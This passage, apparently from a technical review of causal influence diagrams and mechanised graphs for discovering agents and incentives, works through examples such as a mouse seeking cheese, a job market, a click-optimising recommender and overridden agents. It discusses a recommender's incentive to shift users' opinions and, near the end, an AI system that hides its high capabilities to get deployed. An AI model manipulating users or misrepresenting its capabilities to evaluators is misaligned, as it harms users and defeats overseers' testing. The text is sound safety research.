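V̂ ⊥̸ Uᴰ | D, Paᴰ,

where Uᴰ is the set of the agent's utilities downstream of D, Paᴰ is what the agent observes, and ⊥̸ means that an open path exists.

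The known variables are the ones the agent can take as given when it compares actions. Its best action depends only on how likely each level of utility is, given each possible action and what it has observed. If no open path leads from V̂ to the utilities, changing V's mechanism doesn't change those probabilities, so the agent picks the same rule as before, provided it breaks ties in a fixed order.

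The mouse observes nothing, so only D is known. The paths X̂ → X → U and Û → U are both open, so Algorithm 3 predicts that the mouse's rule responds to both the ice and cheese distributions, which matches the result of the leave-one-out test.

An arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another of them. The path D → X → U makes Ũ → D̃ terminal. X is not a utility, so X̃ → D̃ is not terminal. (The published pseudocode leaves out the condition that V must be a utility. Taken literally, it would mark X̃ → D̃ as terminal too, but the accompanying text and proofs include the condition.)

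The job market example shows why the agent's information matters. The worker's utility depends on temperament, education and the job offer, and the firm's depends on temperament and the job offer.

| Mechanism of | Should the worker's rule respond? | Should the firm's rule respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperament | no | yes |
| Worker's decision | – | yes |
| Firm's decision | yes | – |
| Worker's utility | yes, terminal | no |
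| Firm's utility | no | yes, terminal |

Workers know their own temperament, which closes the path from its mechanism to their utility. The firm doesn't know it, so the path to the firm's utility stays open. The firm's response to the worker's rule comes from the path

worker's rule → education ← temperament → firm's utility.

The path is open because two arrows meet at education, which the firm observes. What the firm can infer about temperament from a degree therefore depends on which workers choose to get one.

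Koller and Milch introduced the test for pairs of decisions and proved it sound and complete. Hammond and colleagues extended it to the mechanisms of chance and utility variables. If the test finds no path, it predicts no arrow, and soundness guarantees that the rule does not respond to the mechanism under any choice of numbers. If it finds a path, it predicts an arrow, and completeness guarantees that the rule responds under at least one choice, though it may not under many others.

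### What the conversions preserve

Kenton and colleagues prove two results about converting back and forth. By Theorem 2, if a game graph satisfies the five assumptions of Theorem 1, applying Algorithm 3 and then Algorithm 2 returns the original graph, with the same arrows, labels and colours.

The exam and the assistance game break these assumptions, so converting either graph with Algorithm 3 and then converting it back does not reproduce the original. In the exam, Algorithm 3 draws no arrow into the teacher's rule, so the exam question becomes a chance variable. In the assistance game, the human and the robot become one agent.

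By Theorem 3, applying Algorithm 2 and then Algorithm 3 to a mechanised graph returns the original graph only if two conditions hold. First, Algorithm 1 must have produced the graph from a game that satisfies the five assumptions. Second, every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism must also have an incoming terminal arrow. Since only decisions have incoming terminal arrows, the second condition means that the mechanisms of chance and utility variables do not respond to any other mechanism.

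If a mechanism other than a decision rule responds to a change in another mechanism, the game graph can't show it. Algorithm 2 drops the mechanisms, and Algorithm 3 draws arrows between mechanisms only when they point into decision rules. Two systems can therefore have the same game graph and different mechanised graphs.

### The recommender that optimises predicted clicks

This loss undermined a published safety argument. A content recommender chooses which posts to show a user (D). The posts affect the user's later opinions (H₂), and the posts and opinions both affect how often the user clicks. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used this example to illustrate an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, setting X alone to the value that some action would give it would change the system's expected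 utility. The directed-path rule from the actor-critic example tests for this incentive. The path D → H₂ → clicks satisfies the rule, so a recommender rewarded for clicks may gain by changing people's opinions.

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender instead for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. In the new graph, posts still affect H₂, but no arrow runs from H₂ to the utility. They concluded that the recommender would treat any change in opinions as irrelevant to its performance. It would still have an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it would show people posts they wanted.

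Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, later pointed out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Suppose the recommender shows either two calm posts or two heated ones. Users click each calm post with probability 0.5. They click the first heated post with probability 0.3, but reading it changes their opinions, and they click the second with probability 0.9. A model fitted to past users predicts 1.2 clicks for the heated pair and 1.0 for the calm pair, so the recommender chooses heated posts. If users' opinions did not change, they would click the second heated post with probability 0.3 too. A refitted model would then predict 0.6 clicks for the heated pair, and the recommender would switch to calm posts.

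| How the model predicts clicks | Heated posts shift opinions | Heated posts don't shift opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to past users who saw both posts | heated (1.2 against 1.0) | calm (0.6 against 1.0) |
| Fitted to users who saw each post on its own | calm (0.6 against 1.0) | calm (0.6 against 1.0) |

In the first row, the way opinions change affects the recommender's policy through the path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃. The first arrow represents the fitted model's response to its users, which fails the purpose test. When the predictions are fixed, changing how opinions respond has no effect on the policy, so there is no direct arrow H̃₂ → D̃. The game graph correctly implies that this arrow is absent, but it does not show H̃₂ → Ũ. Both rows of the table have the same game graph.

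The original claim holds for the second row. Everitt and colleagues had written that the model must predict whether the *original* user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts, and they suggested training it on posts offered individually. The condition that makes the system safe in this respect was therefore in the paper's text but not in its graph, so someone who used only the graph could apply the conclusion to the wrong system.

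### Removing opinions from the objective

Kenton and colleagues think the original authors probably had in mind a procedure that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) later spelled out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call parts of the world "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as political beliefs. Their method scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under a default action. If calm posts are the default and do not change opinions, the recommender scores heated posts as though opinions had not shifted. The heated pair then gets 0.6, and the recommender chooses calm posts.

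The recommender then gains nothing from changing opinions, but its posts may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate variables to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They call proving stability an open challenge. The scores are also hard to obtain, because experiments alone can identify them only for effects over a single time step. For longer effects, the designer needs further assumptions or a model of how opinions change.

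### When to trust an incentive analysis

Kenton and colleagues conclude that reading incentives off a game graph is reliable only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables, which is the second condition of Theorem 3. They think this condition is often reasonable, since modellers commonly assume that all mechanisms are independent. But it is least safe for anything fitted to data, including many of the objectives that designers give to machine-learning systems.

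The condition isn't sufficient when there are several agents. The actor-critic system meets it, yet the single-agent rule still gives the wrong answer there.

A violation can also occur in a system that has no harmful incentive. For example, path-specific scores use the opinions that users would have under the default posts, which the recommender's own choice cannot affect. If those opinions began to drift, the scores would still change, and perhaps the policy with them. Designers might also subtract a penalty for how far each post shifts opinions. This would create the same path H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃ in a recommender that avoids shifting them. The path shows that the policy is sensitive to how opinions change. To find out whether the recommender favours or avoids such changes, the experimenter has to look at which posts it switches to.

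### A decision rule drawn as an ordinary variable

Hand-drawn graphs can also go wrong by mixing mechanisms with object-level variables. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action may not be the one carried out, perhaps because a human overrides it or a motor is damaged. The paper extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting step by step, with a function P_A(a | π, s). This is the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the agent's policy is π.

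The diagram has a decision node for the whole policy and an arrow into it from P_A. The arrow is meant to show that the policy an agent learns depends on how others modify its actions. But an arrow into a decision normally shows what the agent knows when it decides, so a reader could conclude that the agent knows before each action how the human will override it.

Kenton and colleagues redraw the system with separate variables for the action the agent chooses (D) and the action carried out (X). The agent observes only the state, and D affects the next state only through X. The mechanism D̃ represents the agent's policy, and X̃ represents how the human overrides actions. The arrow X̃ → D̃ shows that the policy depends on how the human overrides actions.

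The two drawings imply different results if the human changes her override rule for a single run after the agent's behaviour has settled. If the agent observes the rule, it could choose differently on that run, whereas if the dependence is only between mechanisms, it will choose as before and adapt only if the change lasts for many runs. Langlois and Everitt say that a learning algorithm need not observe P_A directly, so the error is in the drawing rather than in their analysis.

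However, the redrawn graph doesn't cover everything in their model, which allows P_A to depend on the entire policy, as when a supervisor inspects a neural network before letting it act. Representing this dependence requires an arrow D̃ → X̃ into the mechanism of a chance variable. A game graph doesn't show this arrow, just as it doesn't show the arrow into predicted clicks.

### A predicted arrow that some learners lack

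Even when the graph is right, the arrow X̃ → D̃ may be missing from the experimental results. Suppose a robot earns 3 by taking a fast route, 2 by taking a slow one and 0 by standing still. A human starts blocking 90% of its attempts at the fast route, leaving it standing still. Choosing the fast route now earns 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, so a robot that maximises its reward switches to the slow route.

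By contrast, Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, estimates the value of each action from the occasions when that action is carried out. The robot still earns 3 when it gets to take the fast route, so the algorithm still rates that route highest, and the robot keeps choosing it and being stopped. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world without overrides, as long as every action continues to be carried out in every state. An experimenter who changed the overrides would therefore find no arrow X̃ → D̃, although X is s-reachable from D.

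The robot is still making a decision, because it would change its route if the rewards changed. But it violates the best-response assumption, because it does not maximise the reward it actually receives. Langlois and Everitt describe such a learner with a second diagram, in which every chosen action is carried out. Farquhar and colleagues likewise read incentives from the modified graph for which their agent is optimal, although the real environment contains more arrows.

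### An audit

These examples suggest a way to check a hand-drawn graph:

1. Make sure that each node describes something that happens on one run. Move policies, learning rules and other lasting features into the mechanisms.
2. Check the arrows between object-level variables with single-run experiments, imposing a suitable decision rule to test what each agent observes.
3. For every decision, use s-reachability to list the mechanisms that its rule should respond to and those it should ignore. Mark which arrows should be terminal.
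4. Add the prediction that the mechanisms of chance and utility variables respond to nothing.
5. Test each prediction by changing one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and use the value and purpose tests to check which arrows are terminal.

In the mouse example, steps 3 to 5 involve 6 possible arrows between mechanisms, while full discovery tests 30 possible arrows of all kinds. In the job market example, the figures are 20 and 90.

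| Result that differs from the prediction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A decision rule responds to nothing | The variable is not a decision, or the process under study had already fixed its rule |
| A decision rule ignores one mechanism it should respond to | The agent did not learn of the change, the change did not alter its best choice, or it does not optimise as assumed |
| A decision rule responds to a mechanism it should ignore | The graph omits an arrow or gives the agent information it lacks |
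| An arrow expected to be non-terminal is terminal | The agent values that variable for its own sake |
| An arrow expected to be terminal is non-terminal | The variable is only a means, or the rule responds for reasons unrelated to its effects |
| A terminal arrow enters the mechanism of a chance or utility variable | The variable is an unlabelled decision |
| A non-terminal arrow enters the mechanism of a chance or utility variable | The game graph hides a dependence, and incentives read from it may be wrong |

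For example, if workers' rules responded to the share of hard-working people, the workers might not know their own temperament after all. If a mouse kept responding to the ice when the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it might like one square for its warmth. The audit would also reveal the error in the actor-critic diagram that leaves out the actor, because that diagram implies that there are no arrows into the actor's mechanism.

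When an experiment doesn't show an arrow that the graph predicts, the experimenter should consider whether the experiment is at fault before doubting the graph. A good follow-up is to make the agent's choice matter as much as possible. For the mouse, this means removing the ice and putting the cheese on the right every time, then on the left every time. If the mouse doesn't respond to this change after enough trips, it is unlikely to be pursuing the cheese.

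Checking that an arrow is absent takes longer than checking that one is present, because the absence has to hold under every setting. It makes sense to start with mechanisms fitted to data or updated over time, such as reward models and click predictors, since these are the most likely to have arrows missing from the graph.

A graph that passes every test may still assign decisions to the wrong agents, because the audit, like Algorithm 2, cannot distinguish a human from a robot with the same utility.

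## Imperfect optimisers, ties and several equilibria

The Q-learning robot makes a decision without maximising the reward it receives, so a graph that assumes a perfect optimiser has one arrow too many. Other agents choose a rule that is nearly the best, choose arbitrarily between equally good rules, or misunderstand the game they are in. Hammond and colleagues account for some of these cases by specifying, separately for each decision, how the agent chooses its rule.

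### Rationality relations

A rationality relation lists the one or more decision rules that an agent might adopt under each setting of the other mechanisms. If the agent plays a best response, the list contains every rule with the highest expected utility. Other relations describe an agent that accepts any rule close to the best, one that always picks at random, or one that minimises its own utility.

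A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the list of rules the agent might adopt. Hammond and colleagues keep an arrow from a mechanism to a decision rule only if the mechanism is relevant to it, so the same game can have different mechanised graphs for different kinds of agent.

The table lists the probabilities with which four kinds of mouse might go right when p = 0.75. The noisy mouse goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/0.2)), where g is its expected gain from going right instead of left.

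| Kind of mouse | q = 0.9 | q = 0.55 | q = 0.45 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best responder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolerates a loss of 0.1 | 0.75 or more | any | any | 0.25 or less |
| Noisy | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Always random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The noisy mouse violates the best-response assumption, but it is easier to detect than a perfect optimiser. When q = 0.9, gritting the ice raises the noisy mouse's probability of going right from 0.88 to 0.97, whereas the best responder goes right every time with or without grit. When its choice makes no difference, the noisy mouse goes right half the time wherever the cheese is. Its rule therefore passes the purpose test, so the algorithms label its decision correctly.

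An experimenter sees only the rule the agent adopts, not the whole list of optimal rules. The agent may keep the same rule when a relevant mechanism changes, because that rule can be on the list both before and after the change. If the list contains several rules, the agent may also switch between them when nothing relevant has changed.

### Tolerating small losses

Moving the cheese from q = 0.55 to q = 0.45 reverses the mouse's best choice, but the mouse loses only 0.05 by choosing wrongly. A mouse that tolerates a loss of 0.1 may keep going right even if it knows q exactly. Extra trips won't change its choice, though they would help a mouse that hadn't noticed the change in q.

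How large a change would force a response? Suppose going right is better by g, and the mouse goes right with probability r. It then loses g(1 − r) compared with the best rule, so a mouse with tolerance ε may adopt any r of at least 1 − ε/g. If the experimenter reverses the advantage, r can be at most ε/g. No rule satisfies both conditions when

g > 2ε.

For a tolerance of 0.1, the gap has to exceed 0.2. With p = 0.75, q therefore has to change from above 0.7 to below 0.3. Without ice, a change from above 0.6 to below 0.4 is enough. The largest possible gap is 1, so a mouse with a tolerance of 0.5, or half a piece of cheese, might never respond to anything.

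By the same inequality, if the mouse does not respond when q changes from 0.9 to 0.1 at p = 0.75, where the gap is 0.4, then either it does not pursue the cheese or it tolerates losses of at least 0.2. Repeating the experiment without ice and with the cheese always on one side raises this minimum loss to 0.5.

### Ties

When choices tie, an agent can adopt any of several rules. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents break ties in a fixed order, but many learning processes break them at random. Suppose a mouse picks a side at random during learning whenever its choice makes no difference, and then sticks to that side. The purpose test for the cheese involves eight settings, with two ways of carrying the mouse to a fixed square and four cheese mechanisms under each. If the experimenter trains one mouse per setting, the test detects the decision only if the four mice in each group all pick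 the same side. Each group agrees with probability 1/8, so both agree with probability (1/8)² = 1/64, and the experimenter will almost certainly miss the decision.

The remedy is to train many mice from scratch under each setting and compare how often each rule appears. About half will go right wherever the cheese is, so the distribution of rules does not change. The tests therefore need only assume that the odds of adopting each rule stay the same when the changed mechanism makes no difference to the agent's utility, which is a weaker assumption than a fixed order.

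Reusing one mouse across settings can bring the problem back. A mouse that has learned to follow the cheese may keep its last rule after the experimenter makes its choice irrelevant. If it last found cheese on the right before one such setting and on the left before another, its rules in the two settings will differ because of its history. Starting each setting with an untrained mouse avoids this.

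### Situations that never occur

Some ties concern only what an agent would do in a situation that never comes up. In the job market, a worker gains 5 from a job offer, and going to university lowers the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. If the firm hires every graduate and nobody else, going to university is worth 4 to a hard worker and 3 to a lazy one, and not going is worth 0.

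If half the workers are hard-working, the only best rule is to go to university regardless of temperament. If all of them are hard-working, the rule "go if hard-working, stay away if lazy" does equally well, because no worker is lazy. The share of hard workers changes which rules are best responses, so it is relevant to the workers' rule. Mishra and colleagues, who assume plain best responses, draw an arrow from the share to the rule.

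The arrow disappears if workers must make the best choice in every situation, including those with probability zero. University is still better for a lazy worker even if no lazy workers exist, so the share of hard workers doesn't affect the workers' choice. Theorem 1 assumes this stricter, subgame-perfect behaviour, and s-reachability also predicts no arrow. For plain best responses, Hammond and colleagues' graphical test also counts a mechanism as relevant if it affects what the agent observes, as long as the decision affects the agent's utility.

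A trained agent is likely to behave more like a plain best responder, since it gets no practice in situations that never arise. The experimenter can easily create such situations by accident. For example, leave-one-out discovery with deterministic mechanisms makes every worker hard-working and then every worker lazy, so each population lacks one type. Comparing populations that are 90% and 10% hard-working would keep both types present and remove the spurious arrow.

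The firm's case is harder because its best decision depends on what it can infer. The firm should hire applicants with a given education if more than a third of them are hard-working. But if every worker goes to university, the game does not determine how likely a non-graduate is to be hard-working, so it gives no basis for preferring one hiring rule for non-graduates over another.

The experimenter can settle the matter by making a few workers skip university. If half the population is hard-working, the firm should hire these applicants when the experimenter picks them at random, but reject them when lazy workers skip more than twice as often as hard-working ones. Game theorists use a similar device, the trembling-hand equilibrium, in which every agent has a small chance of taking each action by mistake.

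### Several equilibria in the job market

Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium when half the workers are hard-working:

| Who goes to university | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | All non-graduates, and graduates with any probability | 5 |
| Half the hard workers | All graduates and 80% of non-graduates | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates, and non-graduates with any probability up to 60% | 3.5 |

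A causal question can therefore have several answers. Suppose someone sends a worker to university without telling the firm. If the firm hires all graduates, the worker's expected utility is 3.5 (5 minus the average cost of 1.5). In the equilibrium where no worker goes to university, the firm might reject all graduates, and the worker's expected utility would be −1.5. Hammond and colleagues report both values instead of choosing one.

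If both rules are free, two experiments under identical conditions could end in different equilibria. An experimenter who changed a mechanism between two experiments might therefore wrongly attribute a difference in equilibrium to that change.

When the firm's rule is fixed, as in leave-one-out discovery, this can happen only if the workers face a tie. Suppose the firm hires every graduate and hires non-graduates with probability b. A hard worker then gains from university when 5(1 − b) > 1, or b < 0.8, and a lazy worker gains when b < 0.6. The workers therefore have one best rule unless b is exactly 0.8 or 0.6.

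The exceptions matter because 0.8 is the firm's hiring rate in the second equilibrium. An agent that randomises in equilibrium must be indifferent between the actions it mixes, so an experimenter who holds the other agents' rules at their equilibrium values creates a tie. It is better to fix those rules at values that make the agent clearly prefer one action.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann gets 1 if the coins match, Ben gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. If Ben shows heads with probability b, heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b.

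Leave-one-out discovery works well on this game. Ann shows heads if Ben always shows heads, and tails if he always shows tails, so an arrow runs from Ben's rule to hers. Ben shows the opposite of whatever Ann always shows, so another arrow runs from her rule to his.

When both players are free to change their rules, there may be no settled behaviour to measure. If Ann always shows heads, Ben switches to tails, Ann follows him, and Ben switches back to heads. The cycle never ends if each keeps responding to the other's latest rule. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

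Breaking ties in a fixed order can remove even that equilibrium. When Ben shows heads half the time, Ann does equally well with every rule and adopts the first in her order. If that is "always heads", Ben shows tails, and the two go back to switching in response to each other. An equilibrium survives only if both players rank the 50–50 rule first. If they don't, Kenton and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the game, because it requires the model to have exactly one solution. Hammond and colleagues' relations keep the equilibrium, since the 50–50 rule is among each player's best responses.

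Even players who always reach equilibrium would mislead the experimenter. Suppose Ann now gets 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. If Ben shows heads with probability b, heads is worth 3b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b, so she is indifferent when b = 0.25. Ben's payoffs have not changed, so he is still indifferent only when Ann shows heads half the time. In the new equilibrium, Ann's rule is the same as before, but Ben shows heads 25% of the time instead of 50%. When both players' rules are free to change, a change in Ann's objective therefore appears to affect Ben's decision but not hers.

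Fixing one rule at a time gives the right answer. If Ben's rule is fixed so that he shows heads 40% of the time, Ann's best choice moves from tails to heads when her payoff changes. If Ann's rule is fixed, Ben doesn't respond to the change. The value of 40% matters because Ann would not respond if Ben always showed the same side. The experiment proposed for the teacher who influences students through a known exam policy needs both rules free, so it is open to errors of this kind.

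Some games have no equilibrium unless an agent can coordinate its own decisions. Suppose Ann writes down heads or tails twice, and forgets her first entry before making the second. If the entries match, Ben wins if he guesses them correctly and Ann wins if he guesses wrongly. Randomising each entry separately makes them disagree half the time, so Ann always does better with two fixed, matching entries, but Ben can then guess them. An equilibrium exists if Ann can flip a single coin in advance and use it for both entries. Hammond and colleagues show that sufficient recall, which Ann lacks, guarantees an equilibrium without such coordination.

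### Agents that misunderstand the game

In all of these cases, the agents know the game. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows the values of the mechanisms and leave the alternative to later work. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) address it in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* by letting each agent have its own beliefs about the game, including about what the other agents believe.

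In their example, a human decides whether to deploy an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1. The system can present its capabilities as low or high, and gets 1 if deployed and −1 if not. The human can see the system's true capabilities and is testing its honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the human, deploying a dishonest one is worth −5, and not deploying is worth 0. However, the system believes that the human can't see its true capabilities and is testing whether they are dangerous. It therefore believes that the human gets 1 from deploying a system with low capabilities and −5 from deploying one with high capabilities.

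In the game that the system believes it is playing, always presenting low capabilities would get it deployed, because the human would learn nothing from the presentation and would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deployment. In the real game, a highly capable system hides its capabilities and the human rejects it, although the human would have deployed it if it had been honest. This pair of rules is not an equilibrium of either game.

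An experimenter could miss that the system's behaviour depends on the human's rule. Suppose the human first deploys only systems that present low capabilities, and then only honest ones. A system that knew the rule had changed would become honest, but one that believed the first rule still applied would present low capabilities both times. The mistaken system's choice depends on what it believes the rule is, and the experiment changed the rule without changing that belief.

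Foxabbott and colleagues prove that their games have equilibria but argue that these can prescribe implausible behaviour when beliefs conflict. They prefer to work upwards through a finite chain of beliefs. In the example, one could start with the rule that the system expects the human to follow, then find the system's best response to that rule and the human's best response to the system.

Repeated trials can correct a mistaken belief, but only if the agent's experience contradicts it. The system would have to try being honest about high capabilities to discover that honesty leads to a better outcome. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that learns about causes from experience. The agent does not know the true causal model. It takes actions that change some variables, partly observes the effects and updates its beliefs.

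An agent can also know the correct causal graph and still reason badly with it. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) models a decision-maker who carries information along only some of the graph's paths, and notes that reasoning from causes to effects is easier than the reverse. The hiring firm has to reason in the harder direction, from education back to the temperament that influences it. A firm that couldn't do this would treat graduates and non-graduates alike, and its rule would not respond to which workers go to university. The arrow from the workers' rule to the firm's would be missing, even though the firm would still be making a decision.

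A false belief can also make Algorithm 2 infer the wrong objective. Suppose a bell rings on the right or the left after each trip, and a mouse wrongly believes that the bell attracts the cheese. If the experimenter makes the bell ring mostly on the left, the mouse starts going left. The bell affects nothing, so there are no effects to cut off, and the mouse's response passes the value test. The response also passes the purpose test, because it stops when the mouse's choice no longer affects where the mouse lands. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the bell a utility, although the mouse only wants cheese.

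The mouse's choices alone may not distinguish this false belief from a real liking for the bell. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reviews a result on recovering the causal graph a person believes in from their choices. The result requires that the person's utility is known in advance, that their choices are noisy in the same form as the noisy mouse's, and that any two causes of the same variable in the graph are directly linked. Even then, it cannot separate graphs that lead to the same predictions. An experimenter trying to discover the utility can't assume it is already known.

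The review describes a method for people in which researchers elicit a person's beliefs about the probability of every outcome under every intervention. Someone who says that moving the bell would move the cheese has a false belief, whereas someone who expects no effect on the cheese and still follows the bell may value the bell itself. A mouse can't answer such questions, but the experimenter can give it enough trips in which the bell and the cheese vary independently and see whether it stops following the bell.

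## How the choice of variables changes what is found

In every example so far, someone had already chosen the variables. The algorithms take that choice as given, and the labels they assign depend on it. Kenton and colleagues describe a choice of variables as a frame in which to model a system, and argue that "decision", "utility" and "chance" are meaningful labels only within a frame. They also say that Algorithm 2 labels a utility's parents as utilities if the modeller leaves out the utility but keeps the parents, and labels a decision's children as decisions if the modeller leaves out the decision but keeps the children.

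### Leaving out the cheese or the choice

Both rules apply to the mouse. Suppose an experimenter records the mouse's choice D and its position X, but not whether it finds the cheese. The cheese is still on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse starts aiming left when the experimenter reverses the ice. X has no children among the recorded variables, so the response passes the value test. It also passes the purpose test, because the mouse stops responding once its choice no longer affects where it lands. The algorithm therefore labels X a utility.

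A second experimenter records X and U but not the choice. X̃ is now how often the mouse ends up on the right. If the cheese moves from mostly right (q = 0.9) to mostly left (q = 0.1), the mouse changes its aim and this frequency falls from 0.75 to 0.25. If there is cheese in both squares or in neither, the frequency stays at 0.75. The arrow Ũ → X̃ is therefore terminal, which makes X a decision.

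The rule for omitted utilities has exceptions. In the job market, the firm's utility has two parents, the worker's temperament and the firm's own hiring decision, and neither becomes a utility when the firm's utility is left out. The firm still responds to the share of hard workers, but the experimenter can't cut the hiring decision off from a payoff that isn't in the model. The response therefore never stops, so it fails the purpose test, and the graph no longer shows the firm as an agent. The rule works when the decision affects the missing utility through the parent, as the mouse's choice does through its position.

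The result can also depend on unrecorded conditions, such as the cheese distribution when the only variables are D and X. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, and the algorithm finds no agent. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. The model with D and X is accurate for a world in which the cheese stays mostly on one side.

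### The thermometer in three frames

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the relativity of labels with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not (C). Suppose there are only two kinds of thermometer, Celsius and Fahrenheit. The workshop either follows the blueprint as written or reads the two symbols the wrong way round. A designer who knows how the workshop reads blueprints and which scale people use will make these choices:

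| How the workshop reads blueprints | Scale in use | Blueprint | Thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Celsius | Celsius | Celsius |
| As written | Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit | Fahrenheit |
| Swapped | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Celsius |
| Swapped | Fahrenheit | Celsius | Fahrenheit |

One modeller includes all three variables: the blueprint (B), the thermometer (T) and the reading (C). The blueprint changes when either the workshop's convention or the scale changes. If the reading no longer depends on the thermometer, the designer stops adapting the blueprint to the convention, so the thermometer is only a means to the reading. The algorithm therefore labels B a decision, T a chance variable and C a utility.

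Another modeller, who isn't interested in blueprints, includes only T and C. The last column of the table follows the scale in use, so the algorithm labels T a decision that serves C. Kenton and colleagues consider this reasonable, since someone did decide to make that kind of thermometer in order to get correct readings.

A third modeller includes B and T but not C. As long as people use Celsius, if the workshop starts swapping the symbols, the designer switches to a Fahrenheit blueprint so that the workshop still produces a Celsius thermometer. The algorithm labels B a decision and T its utility.

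| Variables included | B | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | decision | chance | utility |
| T and C | – | decision | utility |
| B and T | decision | utility | – |

The first two modellers reach different findings about the thermometer's mechanism, T̃, because T̃ refers to different things in their models. When the blueprint is included, T̃ is the relationship between blueprint and thermometer, which is the workshop's way of reading (first column of the table of choices). This doesn't change with the scale in use. When the blueprint is left out, T̃ is the overall distribution of thermometers (last column), which does change with the scale because it depends on what the designer draws.

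The experiments therefore differ, although both modellers would predict the same thermometers. To test for an arrow from C̃ to T̃ in the larger model, the experimenter holds the designer's rule fixed. The smaller model has no such rule, so the designer can draw a new blueprint when the scale changes.

The third frame shows the limits of a utility label. The designer wants a Celsius thermometer only because it gives correct readings, but an experimenter whose variables don't include C can't discover this by cutting T off from C. The label "utility" therefore means that the agent cares about a variable for its own sake or for effects outside the frame. This is true even in the largest frame, where the designer may want correct readings only because they help sell thermometers.

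### One agent or two

Leaving out variables can also change the number of agents found. In the full actor-critic system, Algorithm 2 finds two agents, an actor that maximises the critic's estimate and a critic that tries to be accurate. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser graph with a single agent, A → S → R, in which the action affects the state and the state affects the reward. This graph leaves out the critic's estimates, the estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's score. They consider it equally accurate but less detailed.

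The critic is still part of the system and keeps learning. In the earlier example, where only state 1 brings a reward, inverting the state mechanism still makes the actor switch from action 1 to action 0. The coarse model therefore has a direct arrow S̃ → Ã, which the full model lacked. This arrow replaces the chain from the state mechanism through the critic to the actor.

The actor also switches if the experimenter makes state 0 the rewarding one, so there is an arrow R̃ → Ã. This arrow is terminal, because R has no children here and the response stops if the action no longer affects the state. The arrow from S̃ is not terminal, because the actor ignores the state mechanism when the reward no longer depends on the state. So A is a decision, R is its utility and S is a chance variable.

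This graph shows an incentive that was hard to see in the detailed one. S lies on the path from the decision to the utility, so the directed-path rule allows an instrumental control incentive over it. The incentive is present here because the best action leads to state 1 and a reward of 1, and changing only the state to the value it would have had under action 0 lowers the reward to 0. Kenton and colleagues find the incentive on both S and R, which fits the intuition that the system is trying to influence them.

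Like the coarse graph, the misleading diagram that prompted Paul Christiano's doubts contained one agent. But it kept the critic's variables and treated the action as a chance variable, which is wrong in any frame that includes the action and its reward. The coarse graph leaves variables out but labels the remaining ones correctly.

The coarse graph's accuracy depends on the critic. If the critic steered the actor towards predictable actions instead of high-reward ones, someone using the coarse graph would wrongly expect the system to maximise reward, and no variable in that graph would explain the mistake. The detailed graph at least shows that the critic has a separate objective.

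### When variables can be dropped or merged

Research on causal abstraction examines when a coarse model gives the same answers as a detailed one. Usually, intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must agree with making the corresponding intervention in the coarse model. Some interventions have no counterpart in the coarse model when it leaves out a variable.

Willig, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!*, use a row of five dominoes to explain the problem. To predict whether the last one falls when someone tips the first, a modeller can marginalise the three in between and keep the single rule that the last falls if the first does. But the modeller can't use this rule to predict what happens if someone holds the third domino in place. Willig and colleagues note that earlier consistency results by Rubenstein and colleagues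 (2017) explicitly exclude interventions on the variables the modeller removes.

Their alternative, which they call consolidation, replaces the intermediate equations with one function that takes interventions as an input:

E = ρ(noise, interventions),

where E is the set of variables the modeller wants to keep. The function has to give E the same distribution as the full model under every intervention on an agreed list. If the list is empty, consolidation reduces to ordinary marginalisation.

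For the mouse, marginalising X leaves D → U, with a 0.70 chance of cheese after choosing right and 0.30 after choosing left. A consolidated version would also give the chance of cheese when the experimenter sets the mouse down on the right (0.90) or on the left (0.10). Consolidation replaces part of the graph with a black box, which may be simpler to compute but no longer shows how the intermediate variables affect each other.

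Willig and colleagues allow variables to be merged into clusters only if the modeller can work through the clusters in order, finishing each before starting the next. A path that leaves a cluster and comes back breaks this condition. For example, the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects its cheese. If the choice and the cheese were in one cluster and the position in another, the coarse graph would have arrows both ways between the clusters, and Kenton and colleagues don't allow loops among object-level variables.

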